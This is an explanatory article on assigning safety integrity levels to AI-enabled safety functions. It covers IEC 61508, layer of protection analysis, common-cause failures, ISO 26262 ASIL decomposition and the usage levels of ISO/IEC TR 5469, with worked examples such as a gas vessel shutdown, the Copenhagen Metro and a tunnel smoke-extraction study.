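# Assigning integrity levels to AI-enabled safety functions in safety-critical systems

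## What is a safety function, and what does its integrity level measure?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protection that must act correctly at the right moment, such as a cut-out that switches off an overheating motor, a signalling system that holds a train, or a brake that stops a blade when someone lifts the guard. Engineers identify each protective action separately and set a target for how dependably it must work. The most widely used scheme, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard IEC 61508, grades these targets as safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the least strict, to SIL 4. The IEC published the first edition between 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010, and other committees have adapted the approach for railways, process plants, machinery and road vehicles.

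The scheme was developed for relays, valves and hand-written software. Developers now want to use trained models, whose behaviour comes from data instead of written rules, in the same kinds of equipment, and engineers disagree about how this affects the targets. Some would keep AI out of the protective action. Others would qualify the model for its own target, or judge the complete system by a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The disagreement is hard to follow without the vocabulary of IEC 61508, which is easiest to learn from an example of a machine that contains no AI.

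### The parts of a safety function

A pump fills a steel vessel with gas, and too much pressure would burst the vessel. A pressure sensor on the vessel sends its reading to a small computer called the logic controller. When the reading passes a set limit, the controller closes a shut-off valve in the feed line, so no more gas enters and the pressure stops rising.

The vessel, pump and pipework are the equipment under control, the machine, plant or vehicle whose hazards engineers want to control. The burst is a hazardous event, one that may harm people, property or the environment. The vessel is in a safe state when the feed is cut off and the pressure is below bursting point. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. Here, the safety function is "close the feed valve before the vessel bursts". The sensor, controller and valve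 that carry it out make up the safety-related system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reprints the formal IEC 61508 wording of these terms.

A safety function addresses one specific hazardous event, so if the same valve also closes when a gas detector finds a leak, that is another safety function with its own target. According to a basic guide to the standard by IEC (2004), the safety-related system covers everything needed to carry out the function, from sensor to final actuator, including any critical actions of a human operator. If the controller only sounds an alarm and a person has to close the valve, that person's response is part of the system. Ordinary process control is usually outside it, but a control system that itself carries out a safety function counts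 as safety-related.

Functional safety covers only measures that detect a dangerous condition and respond to it. A thicker vessel wall would also prevent the burst, but it does neither. IEC's guide makes the same distinction for an electric motor. A thermal sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is functional safety, while insulation that withstands the heat is not, although both protect against the same hazard.

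### What it must do, and how dependably

Every safety requirement has a functional part and an integrity part. An overview of the standard by IEC (2022) gives the example of a vessel whose valve opens to release pressure. The functional part is that the valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent rupture. This sets the trip point, the response time and the safe state (valve open), and it comes from the hazard analysis. The integrity part is SIL 2, with a risk reduction of 150. It comes from the risk assessment, which is based on how bad the event would be and how often it would otherwise happen.

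A system can satisfy one half and fail the other. For example, a valve that always opens in under 2 seconds, but at 3.5 bar, is extremely dependable at the wrong task. IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety-related system satisfactorily performs the required safety functions "under all the stated conditions" within a stated period. This probability means little until someone states the conditions, which takes a few lines for a pressure sensor (temperature range, vibration, type of gas) but is much harder for a camera pointed at a street.

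A SIL belongs to a safety function, not to a component. Catalogues advertise "SIL 3 valves" and "SIL 2 software", but *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, from the automation supplier Omron, explains that such a label means the component can support safety functions up to that level. Using the component is not enough by itself to achieve the level. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sensor, the controller and the valve each fail on 0.4% of the occasions when the function has to act. Each figure alone is within the SIL 2 range of 0.1% to 1%. But the function fails if any one of the three fails, so it fails on about 1.2% of those occasions, which is only SIL 1.

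*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) passes the integrity level from the safety requirement to the function that provides it, and then to the system on which engineers implement that function. Where one controller serves several functions, IEC's 2004 guide applies the requirements of the highest level to the whole system, unless the functions are sufficiently independent of one another. A designer who adds a SIL 1 function to a SIL 3 controller must therefore either build the addition to SIL 3 or prove that it cannot disturb the other functions. The same choice arises whenever someone proposes to run a trained model on hardware that already carries a safety function.

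### The numbers behind the levels

IEC 61508 measures dangerous failure in two ways, depending on how often the function has to act. Each occasion when it has to act is called a demand. The standard uses the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) when demands are rare, and the dangerous failure rate per hour (PFH) when they are frequent or the function runs continuously.

| Level | Rare demands: PFD | Risk reduction (1 ÷ PFD) | Frequent or continuous use: PFH | PFH as an average interval between dangerous failures |
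|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11.4 to 114 years |

Each band in both failure columns includes its lower figure but not its upper one. The standard does not apply below SIL 1.

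Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a certification body's guide for newcomers, describes the three modes in the 2010 edition. In low demand mode, the function acts only on demand, at most once a year. In high demand mode, it also acts only on demand, but more than once a year. In continuous mode, it keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation. High demand and continuous mode share the hourly measure. The mode depends on how often the function has to act, not on how long the electronics are switched on. For example, the computer that controls a car's airbag runs on every journey, but most airbags never have to inflate.

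When demands are rare, an accident happens only if the pressure rises while the protection is already broken. The accident frequency is therefore the frequency of demands multiplied by the PFD. In an example from IEC's 2022 overview, one person would die about every 10 years with no safety function. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80, which means a PFD of 1/80, reduces the frequency to about one death every 800 years but doesn't change the severity of the accident. When a function operates continuously, its dangerous failure rate is already close to the accident rate. For example, if the function that holds a train below its speed limit fails dangerously, the train is immediately in danger.

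The two scales give roughly the same hourly accident rate for a function that faces one demand a year, because each PFD band is 10,000 times the PFH band beside it and a year has 8,760 hours.

The same hardware can nevertheless have different SILs in the two modes, because a rarely used device can be tested between uses. Suppose a valve sticks, unnoticed, at a constant rate λ per hour, and a technician tests it every T hours and repairs it if necessary. The chance that it is stuck rises from near zero just after a test to about λT just before the next, so the average, which is the PFD, is about λT/2. With λ at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, the PFD is about 0.009, which is within the SIL 2 band. With a test every five years, it is 0.044, which is SIL 1. If the same valve is used frequently, the yearly test gives no benefit, and the failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is again SIL 1. Nobody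 can check a claim of "SIL 2" unless it includes the mode of operation and the test interval.

### Broken parts and built-in mistakes

The λ in that calculation is the rate of random hardware failures, which come from physical wear or chance. Springs weaken, contacts corrode and chips burn out. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but records from thousands of similar valves give a usable rate.

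Systematic failures, by contrast, come from human mistakes, such as writing down the wrong trip point, forgetting a mode of operation, making a programming error or reassembling a valve backwards after maintenance. They recur whenever the same conditions recur, and only a change to the design, manufacture, procedures or documents removes them. An identical spare part does not help, because it contains the same mistake.

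In the 1970s designers concentrated on random failures. Systematic failures demanded more attention as systems grew more complex, and IEC's 2022 overview gives their importance as the reason for the SIL concept. It cites a study by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, of 34 incidents that involved control systems. The investigators traced 44% of them primarily to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, 20% to later changes, and 15% to operation and maintenance. Nearly two thirds of the primary causes were therefore present before the equipment entered service. The sample, drawn from chemical plants and machinery, is small, and a collection of accidents cannot yield a failure rate, but the share of specification errors is hard to dismiss.

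Software has only systematic failures, since code does not wear out. A program that computes the wrong answer for some combination of inputs will do so every time that combination arrives, and how often it arrives depends on the plant, not the program. A handbook therefore cannot list a failure rate for a piece of code as it can for a type of valve. Complex systems also have too many possible behaviours to test exhaustively. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods, which become more demanding as the integrity level rises. For test coverage, a modest requirement is that the tests take every branch of the program at least once. A stricter one, which the standard highly recommends at SIL 4, is that the tests also show each condition within a decision changing the outcome by itself.

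The resulting grade, systematic capability, runs from 1 to 4 and expresses the confidence that an element's systematic integrity meets the corresponding SIL, provided that the user follows the element's safety manual. "SIL 2 software" is shorthand for the same idea. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* explains such phrases as meaning software that developers built with techniques suited to the systematic requirements of a function at that level. For the vessel's SIL 2 function, engineers calculate a PFD from hardware failure rates, check that the design has enough redundancy, and confirm that each element has the systematic capability it needs. Only the PFD is a calculated probability. The claim that careful methods make software dependable enough to match that figure is a judgement from engineering experience, and it is the scheme's weak point with or without AI.

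### One railway, several levels

The driverless Copenhagen Metro shows how integrity levels are distributed across a working system. METRO Magazine describes its train control as three subsystems, for protection, operation and supervision. Only automatic train protection is critical to safety. It prevents excess speed, makes sure the doors are closed before departure and keeps a second train out of an occupied section of track. BLET, the American locomotive engineers' union, published news that the supplier's train protection components had been certified to European safety standards after an assessment by the independent firm TÜV InterTraffic.

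Safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to individual functions, so the Copenhagen Metro as a whole has no single SIL. *Experience with safety integrity level (SIL) allocation in railway applications* (Wigger, 2001), which predates the current rail standards, reports the levels for the metro's functions. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, cites them. The interlocking, which prevents the system from setting conflicting routes, is SIL 4, and so is the control of the speed profile. Door management on the vehicles is SIL 3, probably because a door fault mostly endangers the people standing next to the door, while a collision endangers everyone on two trains.

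Even SIL 4, the highest level, does not guarantee that a function will never fail, although METRO Magazine writes that the protection subsystem must be "guaranteed never to fail". Lefebvre Renard and colleagues translate SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, which is near the strict end of a band that begins at about one in 11,400 years. The figures apply to each function separately, so a railway with many such functions should expect a dangerous failure sooner. These levels describe the original equipment on lines M1 and M2, where the operator expects to finish replacing the trains and signalling in 2035, according to Metroselskabet's *New signaling system and new trains*.

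### Other sectors, other scales

Road vehicles, machinery and aircraft have scales of their own.

| Scale | Sector and main standard | Grades, from least to most strict | Figures that go with the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | Road vehicles, ISO 26262 | QM (ordinary quality management is enough), then A, B, C, D | Random hardware failures only: below 10⁻⁸ per hour for D, below 10⁻⁷ for C and, as a recommendation, for B; none for A |
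| Performance level (PL) | Machinery, ISO 13849-1 | a, b, c, d, e | Dangerous failures per hour: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for a, down to 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ for e |
| Development assurance level (DAL) | Civil aviation, ARP4754 and, for software, DO-178C | E, D, C, B, A | Failure conditions of the aircraft, per flight hour: 10⁻³ for D, 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻⁷ for B, 10⁻⁹ for A |

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares the scales for aviation, cars and general industry by their hourly rates, which it presents as approximate. The comparison gives a sense of proportion, but it can't be used to convert one scale to another because the figures count different things. The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ applies to a catastrophic condition of the aircraft, whatever combination of faults leads to it, while level A prescribes how rigorously engineers must develop the function. The automotive figure excludes systematic failures.

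The methods for assigning a grade also differ. An ASIL combines the severity of the harm, the share of driving time in which the situation arises, and the driver's ability to avert the harm. The same fault in the same component may therefore be graded ASIL B in an ordinary car, where an attentive driver could handle the hazard, and ASIL D in a car without a driver. Machinery performance levels (PLs) are closest to SILs because they also use dangerous failures per hour, but PL b and PL c both fall within SIL 1, PL a falls below it, and no PL corresponds to SIL 4.

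The required work differs too. *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (2019) reviews comparisons of the standards of six sectors (cars, aviation, industrial automation, nuclear power, rail and space). These comparisons found differences in planning, in how much of the code the tests must cover, and in how independent the checkers must be. The standards also differ in which functions they cover. The European rail standard *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017) does not allow SILs for non-electronic functions, whereas the machinery standard also grades hydraulic and pneumatic controls. A supplier who wants to sell an ASIL D component for a SIL 3 function in a factory has useful evidence but still has to make the argument again under the other standard.

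### Failing with nothing broken

Suppose a railway uses a camera and a trained model to detect obstacles on the track and stop the train. A fallen tree lies across the rails, half in shadow, in a form that was rare in the training images, and the model classifies the track as clear. The camera and processor are working correctly, and a line-by-line review of the code would find no error.

This is called functional insufficiency, a hazardous limit on what a function can do even when nothing in it has broken. The idea is older than its application to trained models. For example, a radar may work exactly as designed and still be unable to tell a parked lorry from an overhead sign. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers such limits as "safety of the intended functionality", separately from failures. Machine learning makes them much more common because, according to the Bureau of Indian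 Standards' text, learned functions are driven less by a specification and more by observation of data. If the training data leave out important cases, the model will get them wrong.

The missed tree can fairly be read as a systematic failure under the IEC 61508 definition, because it has a definite cause, would recur under the same conditions, and could be cured only by a change to the design (more images, another model, a second sensor). ISO/IEC TR 5469 is closer to this reading, since it extends the existing catalogue of measures against systematic failures to cover AI. The practical difference is in how engineers find the fault. A reviewer can find a wrong trip point by comparing the program with the specification. The model's several million parameters can't be checked this way because nobody has a complete specification of what an obstacle looks like, which is usually why engineers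 train a model in the first place.

Using AI does not change the integrity level a safety function needs. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that hazard analysis treats a control system as a black box. The level follows from the consequences of faulty behaviour, by the same methods as for any other electronic system, and only the rules for assessing whether the system meets that level may have to differ. This seems right, because passengers are in the same danger whether a missed obstacle is caused by a relay or a neural network. But it leaves a wide gap between the required level and typical AI performance. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy. If every error were a missed obstacle, 99% accuracy would mean a PFD of 10⁻², just inside SIL 1. The comparison is rough, since accuracy on a set of test images also reflects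 harmless errors and is a poor guide to performance in conditions outside that set.

The established evidence for software, such as code coverage, is less useful for neural networks. Many of them run the same few routines for every image and rely on learned parameters to distinguish a tree from an empty track. Tests with a handful of images can therefore exercise every branch of the code and show full coverage, even if the model has never been given an image of a fallen tree.

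## How is an integrity target set and divided among layers of protection?

Engineers set an integrity target by comparing how often an accident would happen without the safety function with how often the people responsible for the plant will tolerate it. The function must reduce the first frequency to the second. In the process industries, the usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which the analyst first credits every other independent safeguard and then assigns the remaining risk reduction to the safety function.

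Much of the British guidance on LOPA follows from the accident at the Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour cloud exploded. The investigators recommended that the industry assess safety integrity levels by commonly agreed methods. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses*, a task group of companies and regulators then proposed LOPA to make the assessments more consistent. The group's successor, the Process Safety Leadership Group, published detailed instructions in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009).

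### From accident frequency to target

The gas-filled vessel shows the steps, with invented figures. The ordinary pressure control fails 0.1 times a year and lets the pump run on. An alarm sounds, and an operator has time to stop the pump, but misses the alarm 1 time in 10. Without a shutdown function, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. The company has decided that it can tolerate a burst 2 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 50,000 years. The shutdown function therefore needs

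PFD = 2 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 2 × 10⁻³

It may fail on one demand in 500, which is SIL 2.

The tolerable frequency depends on how many people the accident could kill. The risk matrix in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* classes a scenario with one death as "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁵ a year, but a scenario with 11 to 50 deaths only below 10⁻⁷. The vessel's figure of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is in a higher band, where the risk is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. SIL 2 is then a minimum, and the company still has to consider whether a better function would be worth the cost. A limit for a whole site has to cover all its hazards. One common error listed in the guidance is applying an all-hazards target to a single event, which lets each tank or vessel use up the entire allowance.

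A full analysis has more terms than the vessel example. For each cause i of the accident, the analyst multiplies four quantities and then adds up the results:

f = Σ (fᵢ × Eᵢ × Lᵢ × Mᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the frequency of the cause, and Eᵢ is the probability that the necessary conditions are present (a tank can overflow only while someone is filling it). Lᵢ is the product of the PFDs of the protection layers. Mᵢ covers circumstances that are not safeguards, such as calm weather, a source of ignition or the presence of people nearby. The vessel example sets E and M to 1, which is the cautious choice. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reviewed studies from British fuel sites and found that some analysts had counted the same circumstance twice, using low staffing once to argue that nobody would be near the tank and again to argue that an explosion would be unlikely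 to kill.

The sum matters because several causes can lead to the same accident. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) compares analysing one cause with analysing several. Suppose a blocked outlet also causes overpressure in the vessel, occurs 0.15 times a year and relies on the same operator response. The control failure alone requires a PFD of 2 × 10⁻³ and the blocked outlet alone requires 1.3 × 10⁻³, both SIL 2. Without the function, the two causes together would burst the vessel 0.025 times a year, so the function needs a PFD of 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. An analyst who overlooks a cause sets the target too low, and HSE's review found incomplete lists of causes in its sample.

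### When a new controller changes the target

Now suppose the company replaces the ordinary pressure control with an AI controller that uses less energy but fails once a year. With the original single cause and the same operator, the vessel would burst 0.1 times a year without the shutdown function. The required PFD becomes 2 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000 demands, which is SIL 3. The shutdown function contains no AI and has not changed, but its PFD is now ten times too high.

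The company could upgrade the function, improve the controller, or add a layer that supplies the missing factor of ten. That layer might be a mechanical relief valve, or a runtime monitor that switches control from the AI to a simpler controller, if the monitor is independent enough.

An AI controller that is not built to IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, can easily raise the shutdown function's target but can barely lower it, even if it fails less often than the old controller. Under IEC 61511, nobody may claim that an ordinary control system built outside the standard fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or 0.0876 times a year, even if its records look better. The example's 0.1 a year is already close to that limit. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* explains that small changes to the hardware and software of such systems may escape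 the strict change control that safety systems receive. This concern is stronger for a model that its developers retrain.

The figure of one failure a year also needs evidence. The fuel storage guidance prefers records from the same operation or a similar one, and warns that manufacturers' data may come from idealised conditions. A newly trained controller has no operating record, so the analyst has to choose a cautious value.

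The new controller may also affect the operator. The guidance warns that people can come to rely on an assistance function to tell them when to act. If operators of the automated vessel grow less attentive and miss 3 alarms in 10, the required PFD drops to 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is SIL 4. If the controller failed 12 times a year, the shutdown function would face 1.2 demands a year even with the original operator. That would put it in high demand mode, where the target is an hourly failure rate.

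### What makes a layer independent

Analysts may multiply the PFDs of layers only if the layers fail independently. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* requires each layer to be effective, independent of the initial failure and of every other layer, and auditable. Auditable usually means that someone can test the layer realistically at intervals.

An effective layer has to detect the danger, decide what to do and do it in time, without help from another layer. A pressure alarm is therefore only part of a layer, which also includes the sensor, the operator who understands the alarm, and the pump switch or valve that the operator uses. Chambers and Pearson found many studies that claimed credit for an "independent alarm" but described only the detector and the alarm, not how anyone would stop the flow.

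The alarm is independent only if it does not depend on the part whose failure started the sequence. If the pressure control failed because its sensor read too low, an alarm using the same sensor would not sound. A shared final element causes the same problem. Suppose the vessel's operator responds to the alarm by closing the shut-off valve that the shutdown function also uses, and that this valve contributes half of the function's PFD of 2 × 10⁻³. A stuck valve then defeats both layers. The probability that both fail is about 10⁻³ + (10⁻³ × 0.1) = 1.1 × 10⁻³, compared with the 2 × 10⁻⁴ used in the LOPA. With the original controller, the vessel would burst 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, more than five times the tolerable frequency, even though every individual figure in the analysis is correct.

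Human errors can be dependent as well. In one study that Chambers and Pearson examined, one operator read a tank gauge and a colleague checked the level by hand. The analyst gave each an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied them to get a combined probability of one in a million. But two people who work together at one site tend to share habits and assumptions, so a second check may add little or nothing. HSE's human factors experts also consider 0.001 a very low error probability for a single operator.

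The simplest rule is to give no credit to a layer that shares any component with another layer or with the initial failure. A more permissive version of LOPA accepts "sufficient" independence, supported by a detailed study of how each element can fail, but limits the credit. If the alarm runs through the ordinary control system, analysts may claim a risk reduction of at most 10 for it, as in the vessel example. A layer within that limit does not need a SIL, because SIL 1 begins where the PFD falls below 0.1.

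HSL (2016), the laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive, advises that LOPA is poorly suited to complex systems, because significant dependence between failures violates its central assumption that failures are independent. For such systems, analysts can use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through combinations of component failures and can show the same component in several branches.

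### Failures that two channels share

Designers often build redundancy into a single safety function. Suppose two pressure-shutdown channels each have a PFD of 0.02, and either one can close off the gas. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.02 × 0.02 = 4 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, which is in the SIL 3 band. If instead a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a blocked common pipe or the same calibration mistake, the calculation changes:

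- shared failures: 0.1 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻³
- separate failures that happen to coincide: (0.9 × 0.02)² = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴
- total: about 2.3 × 10⁻³

The pair is nearly six times as likely to fail on demand as the simple product suggests, which puts its PFD in the SIL 2 band. Engineers call the shared fraction β (beta). Once β is as large as a tenth, shared failures dominate and adding more identical channels barely helps. A third would lower the PFD only to about 2.0 × 10⁻³. Reducing β to a hundredth, by using different sensors, separate pipes and different maintenance staff, would lower the PFD of just two channels to about 5.9 × 10⁻⁴.

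Even the figure that assumes independence is a little too low if technicians test both channels on the same day, because both are then most likely to be broken just before the next test. Over the test interval, two such channels fail together on an average of about 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, a third more than the product of their average failure probabilities.

β is often the least certain number in the calculation because common-cause failures are rare and each plant has little data on them. It is even harder to estimate for two trained models, since they can make the same mistakes without sharing any hardware.

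### The road-vehicle route

Car makers set targets without estimating an accident frequency. ISO 26262 asks engineers to rate each hazardous event in three ways:

- severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure to the driving situation, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability, for example more than 10% of operating time)
- controllability, from C1 (at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could)

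A lookup table converts the three ratings into a grade. Adding the digits gives the same result: a sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. The same steering fault can therefore be ASIL B with an attentive driver (S3, E4, C1) and ASIL D without one (S3, E4, C3).

The process industry has a similar method, the risk graph, which combines ratings for consequence, exposure, the chance of avoiding the harm and the likelihood of the event. Both methods are quick and depend on judgement. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) criticises risk graphs because different assessors reach different results and because the method does not separate the contributions of several safeguards.

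A designer cannot obtain a lower ASIL by promising a more reliable part, because the component's failure rate is not one of the three automotive ratings. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the ASIL as the degree of rigour that the work requires, for example in testing and documentation. AI can still affect one of the ratings. Driver assistance that works well for months may leave a driver less ready to take over, and engineers would then have to lower their estimate of controllability.

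### Splitting an ASIL

The requirements beneath each safety goal receive its ASIL. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) calls this inheritance and states that a requirement serving several goals receives the highest ASIL among them. If a goal is ASIL D, every element it depends on is normally ASIL D as well.

ASIL decomposition lets designers reduce the grade by dividing a requirement between redundant elements. The standard permits these combinations, with the original grade in brackets:

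| Original grade | Permitted divisions |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

Engineers still integrate the two elements under the rules for the original grade, shown in brackets, and the numerical targets for random hardware failures do not change. Decomposition relaxes only the rigour required to develop each element.

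According to *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019), a safety requirement can be divided between elements only if each can fulfil it by itself and they are sufficiently independent. For example, the designers of a car that must brake for pedestrians might pair a trained camera model with a conventional radar channel that reliably detects other vehicles but often misses people. Although the channels are redundant for a stationary lorry, the radar cannot fulfil the pedestrian requirement by itself, so the designers cannot divide that requirement between the two channels.

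Whether redundancy helps also depends on the type of failure. If either channel can apply the brakes, the car fails to brake for an obstacle only when both channels fail, but one faulty channel can make it brake sharply for no reason. If both channels must agree, a single fault can prevent necessary braking, while unnecessary braking requires both to fail. The same pair therefore cannot justify lower grades for both "brake when necessary" and "do not brake without cause".

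The independence condition requires searching for causes that could make both elements fail. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives the example of two neural networks that receive images from the same camera, so a corrupted sensor might cause both to fail. Separate cameras would remove that cause but not a shared gap in the training data. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) therefore proposes that separate teams train different models on different data.

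Running several models in parallel does not by itself lower the ASIL. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* finds no method other than decomposition for lowering an ASIL after the hazard analysis, and concludes that each redundant model may still need measures against systematic failures at the original level. This makes D(D) + QM(D) attractive to AI developers, because a conventional element carries the whole ASIL D requirement and the model needs only ordinary quality management. However, the conventional element must then be able to perform the safety function alone.

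Engineers normally argue at design time that a vehicle's redundant subsystems are independent. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which the vehicle does part of this check during operation, assessing the subsystems' independence and diversity and configuring monitoring and voting accordingly. This could help with cars whose components change after sale, but a runtime check can find only the kinds of dependence its designers anticipated.

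*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard mostly assumes a faulty function can switch itself off and leave the vehicle safe. An automated car without an attentive driver has to keep steering after a fault. If one half of a B(D) + B(D) pair fails on a motorway, the car depends on a single grade B element until it has stopped somewhere safe.

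### Functions that act after the event

The functions discussed so far prevent the hazardous event, but others, such as sprinklers, smoke extraction and evacuation systems, reduce the harm afterwards. LOPA handles these mitigation functions badly because it assumes a single consequence, which a layer either prevents or does not. For example, a wall around a fuel tank may keep spilt petrol out of the groundwater but does nothing about the vapour cloud. Mitigation functions also tend to share equipment.

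Jahanian proposes a method that begins with the equipment. The analyst lists the subsystems, marks which functions need each one, and goes through every combination of working and failed subsystems. Each combination determines which functions succeed and therefore how severe the outcome is. The analyst adds up the frequency of each outcome, compares it with a tolerable frequency, and lowers the PFD required of the function in question until every outcome is within its limit.

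Jahanian uses the method to find the SIL for automatic smoke extraction in a 6 km road tunnel with an assumed 0.7 fires a year. The figures are altered to protect confidential project data. Five functions respond to a fire: automatic and manual fire suppression, automatic and manual smoke extraction, and evacuation. They rely on ten subsystems, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. One subsystem detects incidents using cameras and image processing, and has an assumed PFD of 0.05.

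| Outcome | Tolerable frequency per year | With a PFD of 0.1 | With a PFD of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (deaths) | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.000975 |
| Major (permanent disabilities) | 0.01 | 0.0103 | 0.00834 |
| Moderate (hospital treatment or large financial loss) | 0.1 | 0.0292 | 0.0201 |

The last column meets every limit, so the target is a PFD of 0.004, or SIL 2. The paper later gives the target as 0.0021 without explanation, but that is also SIL 2.

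The result depends heavily on shared equipment. People die in this model when both kinds of smoke extraction and the evacuation fail, and all three need the plant control system. Jahanian's figures imply that failures of this subsystem account for more than half of the catastrophic outcomes. An analyst who multiplied the three functions' PFDs as though they were independent would get a catastrophic frequency of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, less than a tenth of the model's true value. Smoke extraction would then seem to need a PFD of only about 0.04, which is SIL 1.

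The method still assumes that the ten subsystems fail independently, so the analyst has to include a cause such as a power cut as a separate subsystem. It also treats each function as either working or failed. Jahanian gives the example of a ventilation damper with several slats, for which the analyst has to choose a threshold, such as 60% of the slats open, and call anything less a failure. The PFD does not account for whether a detector covers the place where the fire starts, or whether the fans can clear the smoke from a large fire. The camera system, for example, may be in perfect order and still fail to recognise a fire behind a lorry.

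### Why the right number does not earn the level

The SIL a designer may claim is the lowest of those supported by the calculated PFD, the hardware architecture and the systematic capability. A function with a PFD in the SIL 3 band therefore qualifies for SIL 3 only if its architecture and systematic capability also support at least SIL 3.

Because failure rates are uncertain, IEC 61508 limits the SIL that a design with little redundancy can claim, however low its calculated PFD. Under the more common of the standard's two routes, the limit depends on how many faults the hardware can tolerate and what share of its failures are harmless or detected by its diagnostics. For complex electronics in which this share is between 60% and 90%, a single channel can claim at most SIL 1, two redundant channels SIL 2, and three SIL 3.

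Systematic capability sets the other limit. Chambers and Pearson found that most of the LOPA studies they reviewed did not adequately consider systematic failures in the control system. Redundancy can raise systematic capability only to a limited extent. If two sufficiently independent elements each have a systematic capability of 1, and the function fails only when both fail, the designer may claim 2 for the combination. Adding more elements of the same kind does not raise it to 3.

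Suppose the two channels, each with a PFD of 0.02, have diagnostics in the 60–90% range and a systematic capability of 1. If their failures were independent, their combined PFD of 4 × 10⁻⁴ would fall in the SIL 3 range, but both the architecture and the systematic capability limit the pair to SIL 2. If one channel contained a trained model with no recognised systematic capability, the designer could not claim the step up to SIL 2, and the pair would stay at SIL 1.

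## When is an AI component part of a safety function?

The limits on the SIL that designers may claim apply to every element that carries out the safety function. Engineers therefore have to decide whether a trained model is one of those elements. A model that closes a shut-off valve by itself clearly is. Models that check sensors for faults, write code for shutdown controllers, control the process during normal operation or advise control room operators are harder to classify.

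ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, classifies AI components on two scales. The usage level grades how closely the AI is involved in a safety function, and the technology class grades how far known methods can establish the AI's safety properties. An AI standards committee wrote the report in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508 (Egawa and Mariani, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, 2022).

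TR 5469 presents this as "an example of a classification scheme". It is a technical report, so it gives engineers information rather than binding requirements, and another committee could set the boundaries between classes differently.

### Six levels of involvement

The gas-filled vessel from the earlier sections can illustrate every usage level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the vessel |
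|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make the function's decisions automatically | A model reads the sensors and decides when to close the shut-off valve |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make those decisions | A model looks for faults in the pressure sensor and alerts a technician |
| B1 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can make automatic decisions | A model writes the shutdown logic, which then runs on an ordinary controller |
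| B2 | Helps only during development, with no automatic decision-making | A model suggests extra test cases to the engineers who wrote the logic |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model runs the ordinary pressure control |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model forecasts next month's gas bill from a copy of the plant's records |

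A1 is the closest involvement, so the letters run in the opposite direction to the road-vehicle grades, where ASIL A is the least strict integrity level.

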